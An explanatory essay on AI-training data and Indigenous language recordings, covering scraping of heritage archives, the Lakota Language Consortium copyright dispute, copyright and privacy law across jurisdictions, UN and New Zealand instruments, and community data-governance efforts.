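The statement helps only if a company sends a request. In April 2025, GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University, sent a survey to mailing lists for people who run online collections at museums, libraries and archives. It received 43 responses from Europe, North America and Oceania, and followed up with nine live interviews and eight by email.

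Thirty-nine of the 43 respondents had seen a recent increase in traffic. Of these, 27 attributed it to bots collecting AI training data, and another seven thought such bots might be contributing. The bots came in short swarms, and many institutions noticed them only when their sites failed. Robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that bots should leave alone, did little to stop them. The bots affected openly licensed and restricted collections in much the same way, so GLAM-E Lab concluded that legal terms made no apparent difference to them.

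The survey is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but it cannot show how common it was because, as GLAM-E Lab acknowledges, institutions in trouble were more likely to reply. Few had tracked bots before the crisis, so many had no reliable earlier figures. The link to AI training is partly guesswork, because some bots hide who runs them and a search engine's bot can look much like one collecting training data. The survey did not measure how much of the copied material was used to train a model.

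Libraries have tried to block the bots. The University of North Carolina's library tried several defences, but the crawlers adapted to each, for example by sending requests through home internet connections. Duke, a founding signatory of the statement, makes visitors' computers do a little work before they can open a page. One reader hardly notices this, but the work adds up for a bot requesting a million pages. Authors Alliance's *Institutional Repositories and AI Scraping* considers such technical barriers more effective than licences or terms of service, though they can also shut out scholars who want to analyse a whole collection.

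People who ask archives for training data may get less than those who crawl it without asking. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests* (2026), an online discussion, a Dutch library practitioner writes that the makers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, asked what they could use and got only public-domain material. There were signs that large commercial companies had meanwhile crawled newspapers still under copyright. The European linguists who asked for the Algonquian verb guides had a similar experience.

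Authors Alliance prefers a paid channel. The Wikimedia Foundation sells structured data feeds to companies including Amazon and Meta, and the income pays for its servers while Wikipedia stays free for readers. A paid feed would reduce the load on a language archive's servers too. But Wikipedia's contributors wrote for the public under an open licence, and an archive cannot sell a feed of elders' stories unless it has the right to offer them.

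### Rules at the language archives

PARADISEC's rule on AI, described in the first section, leaves it unclear whether a company may release a recogniser trained on restricted recordings. The statement's four classes would help clarify this. PARADISEC could, for example, permit evaluation, permit fine-tuning if the model stays under the archive's control, and refuse general training.

The bans on commercial use at ELAR and AILLA rule out most companies. They are harder to apply to a university laboratory that trains a speech recogniser for research and then publishes the weights. The laboratory has made no money, but any company could download the weights. It is also debatable whether weights count as material that ELAR's users may not pass on.

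The Endangered Languages Project, one of the organisations behind Pine's guide, has a simpler rule that bars the use of materials hosted on its site to train any AI model. The rule appears in its *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools*, which responds to several articles, apparently written by AI, that falsely claimed the project was building language models from the resources people share on its site. The statement says such training would be "profoundly unethical". Like the ban on scraping the Algonquian dictionaries, the rule has no exceptions, but crawlers can ignore it.

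Read literally, the ban also covers a small speech recogniser that speakers build for themselves, although the guide explains how communities can develop such tools on their own terms. The project says it may change its own use of AI as more ethical tools appear. A community that has its own copies of the recordings does not need the site's permission to train on them.

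## What the law lets speakers and communities decide

A company can ignore an archive's rules far more easily than a court order. Copyright is the law that courts apply most often to recordings and texts, and outsiders who published language materials can own the copyright in them. A dispute over this involving Lakota people at Standing Rock, a reservation in North and South Dakota, drew national attention in 2022.

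### A copyright notice to a Lakota teacher

The Lakota Language Consortium makes dictionaries, children's books and a phone keyboard. Its founders, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, are not Native. From 2005 Ullrich worked on a Lakota dictionary with elders at Standing Rock, including Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker born in 1933. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, who teaches Lakota at a high school, looked for recordings of her voice. The tribal radio station gave him its recordings. By his account, Ullrich told him that the consortium could not share its own without a grant.

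Taken Alive began posting daily lessons on Facebook based on what his grandmother had taught him. Schafer reports in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* that Taken Alive used nothing the consortium had produced but soon received a copyright infringement notice. He asked why he needed a company's permission to use his ancestral language.

The consortium did not answer Schafer's questions. In 2023 it complained to South Dakota's education authorities that Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, had "embarked on an unrelenting and malicious campaign to defame" the organisation and its leaders. The authorities ruled for the couple, who kept their teaching licences. The consortium says on its website that it is working to transfer ownership of the language data to archives at Standing Rock and Pine Ridge, another Lakota reservation. Most of its board members are Native.

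The Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council voted unanimously to banish the Lakota Language Consortium, according to a local news report, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council banishes Lakota Language Consortium*. The council's May 2022 resolution also requires future outside language projects to fairly pay people who supply language services. In October 2024 the council approved a lawsuit to obtain the consortium's recordings of tribal citizens and the works derived from them.

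The ban keeps the consortium off the reservation, but it cannot transfer a copyright. In the United States, an author transfers copyright only by signing a written document, so the consortium's claim to Delores Taken Alive's sentences depends largely on what she signed. Schafer describes no such document, and Taken Alive's grandson did not know whether anyone had paid her. Copyright doesn't cover single words or short phrases. If his lessons came from his memory of her teaching, the notice had little legal basis, but a teacher has to deal with a legal threat even when it is weak.

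Tribes can also make rules before a linguist arrives. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court recognised that a tribe may regulate outsiders who enter contracts or similar relationships with it or its members. A tribal research code could therefore require linguists to leave copies with the tribe and ask permission again before any new use. The code would give the tribe much less control over recordings that left the reservation years ago.

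### An elder's story on a 1975 tape

Suppose a university linguist recorded an elder telling a story in 1975. The elder signed nothing and died in 1985. The tape stayed unpublished in the university's archive, and a company now wants a digital copy to train a speech recogniser.

Copyright covers two things on this tape, one of which is the recorded sound. In the European Union and Canada, the right in the sound belongs to whoever arranged the recording, probably the university, and lasts for 50 years if nobody publishes the tape or presents it to the public, so it ended on 31 December 2025. In the United States, the speaker and the person who makes the recording can both be its authors, so the elder's family may own part of the copyright.

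Anyone may retell a traditional plot, but the words and details an elder chooses in telling it can also be original enough for copyright. That right passes to the elder's heirs and lasts for 70 years after the elder's death. The linguist has a separate right in any translation. The family therefore has the longest-lasting claim in Europe and Canada, but may not know that the tape exists.

The 1996 Performances and Phonograms Treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gives rights to performers of "expressions of folklore", including storytellers. These rights last at least 50 years from the recording. The United States gives a separate right of this kind only to musicians.

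| Right in the unpublished tape | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sound | Until the end of 2095 if the university counts as the author | Ended in 2025 | Ended in 2025 |
| The elder's telling | Until the end of 2055 | Until the end of 2055 | Until the end of 2055 |
| The elder's right as a performer | None for a spoken story | Ended in 2025 | Lasted until 2025 at most |

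If heirs disagree about a licence, copyright law in the United States and Canada gives the elder's community no vote. Suppose the elder's five grandchildren inherit the copyright. In the United States, any one of them can give a company a non-exclusive licence, as long as they share the income with the others. In Canada, co-owners generally all have to agree, so any one of them can block the licence.

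Privacy law protects living speakers more than dead ones. A recorded voice counts as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a living speaker can object to its use or ask for its deletion. The regulation does not apply to the dead, although member states may add their own rules. Canada's federal Privacy Act, which applies to government bodies, protects information about a person for 20 years after death, in this case until 2005. New Zealand's Privacy Act defines an individual as a living person. Relatives the elder mentions on the tape may still have their own claims.

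A few American states protect a person's voice after death. California protects it for 70 years, but only if the voice had commercial value when the person died, so the law would cover a singer but rarely a village elder. It applies to copies of the voice, so it would not stop a company from using recordings to train a speech recogniser that only produces text.

Two Australian cases come closer to recognising a community's authority. In 1940 Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford religious secrets, which he later published in a book. In *Foster v Mountford* (1976), a court stopped the book's sale in the Northern Territory because the men had told him the secrets in confidence. The reasoning does not depend on copyright, so it could cover a tape of ritual knowledge long after the copyright had expired. It would not cover an ordinary story that an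 elder told freely.

In *Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998), a company had printed an Aboriginal artist's painting on fabric. The court refused to treat the Ganalbingu people as co-owners of the copyright, but held that the artist owed them a duty not to exploit the painting contrary to their customary law, and that they could sue if he failed to act against an infringer. A similar duty might prevent a grandchild who inherited a recording of a clan's story from selling it, but a court would first have to extend the duty from the artist to an heir.

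### Copying the story to learn the language

The company wants the patterns of the language rather than the elder's story, and copyright does not protect those patterns. But the company has to copy the tape before a model can learn from it, and the family's claim is based on that copying. Whether the copying needs permission depends on the country.

Under the American defence of fair use, courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), a federal judge rejected the defence for Ross, which had trained a rival legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. In June 2025, a San Francisco judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Two days later,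 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases. All three are trial-court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

The elder's family would struggle under this reasoning. Nobody sells the story, so the family could not easily show lost sales, and a speech recogniser doesn't compete with a story. It would help them somewhat that the tape is unpublished. They would also have a stronger case if the company had obtained its copy unlawfully, or if the community sold its own transcription service and the recogniser took its customers, as in *Ross*. But the harm communities usually describe is loss of control, which the market test does not measure.

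Even a family that won a copyright suit might get little. American law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 a work only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began, and few families register old tapes. Anthropic settled the piracy claims in *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, but the settlement covered only registered books.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightholder has reserved the right to mine them. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

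A notice in plain words may therefore not be enough. A photographer sued the German non-profit LAION for including his picture in a dataset for training image models. The photo agency's website terms prohibited automated downloading. In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court held that the terms, written in ordinary language, were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. The notice against scraping on the Algonquian dictionaries could fail for the same reason. The reservation also has to come from the rightholder, which for the 1975 tape is now the elder's family, so an archive might not be able to make it.

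Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations and heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out, and contract terms that forbid such mining have no effect. The European linguists who asked for the Algonquian verb guides could probably have copied the public pages under this exception, but they accepted the refusal. Both exceptions require lawful access, so in Europe a password protects a recording much better than a notice.

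The text and data mining exceptions may also not cover what a model memorises. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that this went beyond text and data mining. A language model that could recite the elder's story would raise the same problem. The ruling would seldom help against a speech recogniser, which transcribes the audio it is given.

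Canada and New Zealand have no exception for text and data mining. A developer there would have to rely on fair dealing, which permits copying for listed purposes such as research. The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted "research" to include commercial research in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). New Zealand's Copyright Act allows only one copy on any one occasion, a limit that suits individual study better than model training. In November 2025 an Ontario court ruled that it could hear Canadian news publishers' case against OpenAI, but did not decide whether the training was lawful.

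National law also applies mostly within a country's own borders. If a company copies Māori recordings onto servers in California, an American court would judge that copying by American law, even though the recordings come from New Zealand. The company could also train in Japan, where the Copyright Act has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial analysis, since 2019.

### Rights that belong to a people

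Copyright belongs to an author or owner, while Indigenous-rights instruments recognise rights held by a people. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over it. Under Article 11, states should provide redress for cultural and intellectual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent. An elder's story is an oral tradition, so the Declaration covers a recording of it more directly than any copyright statute does. But the Declaration is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, so it gives the elder's people no claim they could bring against a company.

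Countries can write the Declaration into their own law. Canada's 2021 Act requires the federal government to make its laws consistent with the Declaration, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2024 that the Act brings the Declaration into Canadian law. Because the duty falls on the government, a First Nation could use it to press for a change to the Copyright Act, but could not simply cite Article 31 to stop a company from training a model.

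WIPO's 2024 Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge covers patents, not recordings. An applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a plant, and on traditional knowledge about it must disclose which people supplied the knowledge. If the elder's story described a medicinal plant and a company patented a drug based on it, the company might have to name the elder's people, but it could still train a speech recogniser on the story. WIPO's members have discussed stories, songs and other traditional cultural expressions separately for more than twenty years without adopting a treaty on them.

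New Zealand has the most detailed proposal. In 1991 members of six iwi brought a claim known as Wai 262 to the Waitangi Tribunal, which examines alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. Two of the six, Ngāti Kuri and Te Rarawa, are among the five iwi that own Te Hiku Media. The Tribunal's 2011 report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, recommended a commission that could hear objections to offensive uses of Māori works and knowledge. Under its proposal, anyone who wanted to make commercial use of a work that has a *kaitiaki*, or guardian, would have to consult the guardian and sometimes get consent.

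The report's recommendations would suit the elder's tape well, because they give a role to guardians who have a relationship to a particular work, even if they own no copyright. They would be less suited to phrases that volunteers read aloud for a speech recogniser, since these may contain no traditional story. The recommendations are advice, and the government has not set up the commission.

The Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014, a much narrower New Zealand law, is binding. It requires commercial publishers of the haka *Ka Mate* to credit its composer, Te Rauparaha, and identify him as a chief of Ngāti Toa. The iwi (tribe) can ask a court to declare that someone has broken this rule, but it cannot refuse a use. Still, the Act shows that a legislature can give a right to an iwi without first finding an individual author.

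| Instrument | Whom it binds | Effect on training with the 1975 tape |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration, Article 31 | Nobody directly | Supports the people's claim, but gives no remedy against a company |
| Canada's 2021 Act | The federal government | None until copyright law changes |
| WIPO treaty of 2024 | Countries that join, once 15 have done so | None |
| Wai 262 report | Nobody | None unless New Zealand adopts its proposals |
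| Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act | Commercial users of one haka in New Zealand | None |

### Geneva in July 2026

The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advises the UN Human Rights Council on how to apply the Declaration, but it cannot order a state or a company to do anything. CADE's *UN expert mechanism to discuss Indigenous Peoples' rights in conflict and AI* describes it as a body of seven independent experts. The Mechanism's draft study, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), discusses consent, data sovereignty and the impact of AI.

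The experts returned to AI in one panel at their session of 13 to 17 July 2026, and the results are to go into the annual report to the Human Rights Council. The Implementation Project, which attended in support of Native American tribes, reports that Valmaine Toki became the new chair.

Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University in Montreal, told the panel that people often use the term "data sovereignty" with little agreement on what it means. She pointed out that neither Canada nor the United States has a central legal framework for it. Non-profit organisations have filled the gap with research standards, which governments may support but which are not strictly binding. She also asked whether Indigenous peoples, "or anyone else on the planet", have a right to refuse.

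Other speakers proposed remedies, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript. The representative of the world's national human rights institutions called for ways to challenge AI decisions and obtain redress. A Russian legal scholar proposed a complaints procedure for rights violations involving AI. Australia's representative also supported clearer redress, but the measures she described, such as an AI safety institute and a duty of care for online services, are not specific to Indigenous data.

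In *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that others were already scraping its peoples' languages and oral histories without consent. It argued that clicking a box is not free, prior and informed consent, because many people have not read or understood the terms and because the knowledge is collective. It asked companies to prevent commercial use without collective consent, and asked the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples to issue guidance specifically on AI. Such guidance would not bind companies, but it could help a community in negotiations or give legislators a model for a law.

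The European Union stresses in its *19th Session* (2026) statement that AI can help revitalise Indigenous languages. The EU already has binding law on copying for AI, but that law is weak for Indigenous peoples because only a rightholder can opt out. Letting a community opt its recordings out would be a more concrete step than another declaration of support.

### A lunch in New York and six places

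UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre in New York, are working on forms of data governance that communities can set up themselves. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* defines a data commons as a shared framework through which a community decides how others manage, access and use its data, with the benefits returning to the community. A commons could hold recordings and have a council of speakers decide each request to train a model on them.

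The incubator took applications from 18 June to 14 August 2026. Applicants had to be Indigenous-led and have the support of their community or an institution. Indigenous experts choose five or six teams, which get six months of workshops, mentoring and help with governance and proposals. At the end, the teams present their plans to potential funders. The incubator does not create the commons itself.

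It attracted 180 applications from more than 50 countries, so about one in thirty will get a place. The number of applications is good evidence that many communities want this kind of control. The GovLab (2026) announced an invitation-only lunch on 22 September for 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and existing or potential partners to discuss how to meet the demand. Until the funding arrives, it will not be clear whether a finished commons can refuse a large company and still pay its staff.

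Microsoft's part in the project is a little awkward. Its director of data policy says that communities should be able to steward their data and benefit from it. But in describing its work with the government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, Microsoft calls its approach open source, with tools and datasets available to partners everywhere. A community might choose that approach, but a commons has to allow other choices. *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, reports a similar concern from a webinar where Indigenous experts warned that a single governance model for everyone becomes a tool for top-down pressure.

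### "Nobody owns a language"

In 2012 the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, a language the Centre has reconstructed from records of Tasmania's original languages. The Wikimedia Foundation refused because copyright cannot stop people from using or discussing a whole language. Some Māori have made a similar argument about their own language.

The Foundation was right on this point. If a people or a company could own a language, it could forbid a grammar, a poem or a critical article in it. The owner might also use that right against the language's own speakers, and Ray Taken Alive felt that the copyright notice he received was such an attempt.

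Controlling a recording is a much smaller claim than owning a language. Deciding who may copy recordings of Delores Taken Alive's voice, for example, does not require owning Lakota. If a community refuses to release its elders' tapes, a company can still learn the language from books or hire willing speakers, as Meta did for its own recordings.

As the number of speakers falls, controlling recordings of a language comes closer to controlling the language itself. If no fluent speakers are left, as with Muruwari, people have to learn the language mostly from the tapes. The case for a custodian then has to rest on the recorded speaker's wishes and the descendants' interests. That case can be strong, but it weakens over generations. A great-grandchild has a good claim to decide how a family story is used, but a weaker claim to prevent another descendant of the same people from building a dictionary.

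### When members disagree

The Standing Rock council speaks for one tribe, and Lakota people live on several reservations. Nine tribes sent letters supporting Ray Taken Alive and his wife in 2023, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe at Pine Ridge did not. It had previously supported the consortium, which works with three schools there.

Standing Rock's own citizens disagreed too. In June 2022 the radio programme Native America Calling brought together two Standing Rock Sioux, Tipiziwin Tolman, who sat on the consortium's board, and Jennifer Weston, who had helped write the resolution banning it. In Myles's *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, the trickster Uŋktómi teaches each reservation a different spelling. He laughs as adults fight over which is correct while fewer children speak the language, and laughs even more when outsiders copyright the language and sell it back.

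Disagreement within a community is a poor reason to ignore its institutions, since people disagree about most things that governments decide. A company that waits for unanimity is unlikely ever to get an answer, and one that looks for a single friendly speaker will almost always get a yes. It makes more sense to ask the body closest to the particular recording. For a Standing Rock elder's tape, that would be the family and the Standing Rock council. The Oglala could decide differently about their own elders' tapes without overruling anyone. The guardians in Wai 262 would work in much the same way.

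Some peoples have elected bodies for such decisions. One is Norway's Sámi Parliament, whose executive council includes Maren Storslett, a speaker on the Geneva panel. But the Sámi also live in Sweden, Finland and Russia, so even an elected parliament may not cover all of a language's speakers. Elsewhere the recognised leaders may be in dispute, or may have little interest in the language. Arista warned the panel against project leaders accepting somebody's identity in place of knowledge and authority.

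A collective refusal should also have limits. It can reasonably cover old recordings whose speakers can no longer be asked. It should not stop living speakers from recording their own voices for a company, although a community may ask them not to share sacred stories. Since training is hard to undo, a community that cannot agree has good reason to wait. But waiting always favours the opponents, so setting a date to reconsider would be fairer to younger members who want the tools.

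### Languages left out

Getting consent takes time, so a developer with a deadline may choose languages where it takes less. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The participants include Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation (ABC News, *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI*, 2026).

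Speakers of small languages have reason to worry about being left out. Artdaily's *Conference explores the digital survival of Indigenous languages* (2026) reports on a lecture by Manuel Mager Hois of Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana about the widening gap between languages with huge digital collections and Indigenous languages with very few resources. In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, published in the United Nations' magazine (United Nations, 2026), Park (2026) calls for Indigenous peoples to be at the centre of the AI ecosystem and warns that models with little data on them may reduce thousands of communities to a few stereotypes.

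The UN's transcript of the Geneva panel, produced by speech recognition software, shows the practical effects of poor recognition. Storslett opened with a greeting, presumably in Sámi, which the software turned into a garbled line beginning with *kiitos*, Finnish for "thank you". It also turned EMRIP, the Expert Mechanism's abbreviation, into "the Emirate". A better recogniser would have helped her, and she told the panel that she wants such tools. She also asked for money for institutions like the Sámi AI Lab at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences, and for real influence over how others use Sámi data.

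Consent rules are also rarely the main reason companies neglect a language. A company trying to reach three billion people gains most from languages with millions of speakers, and Kalamang's 130 speakers add almost nothing to that total, whether or not they consent. Small languages can get tools when a state pays for them. The Russian scholar on the panel said that Yandex, a Russian technology company, covers 21 of the country's Indigenous languages, with speech recognition and synthetic voices for six. He did not say what the speakers had agreed to.

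The objection does hold for tapes whose owners nobody can find. A strict rule would leave such a tape unused even if every living descendant would welcome a recogniser. Canada's Copyright Board can license some works whose owners cannot be located, but only published works and published sound recordings, so the elder's unpublished story is not covered. A legislature could extend the scheme to archived speech, give the speaker's community the first right to apply, and limit each licence to a few years. A school that wanted a recogniser could then go ahead. A grandchild who turned up later could object to the next licence, but could not undo the training of the first model.
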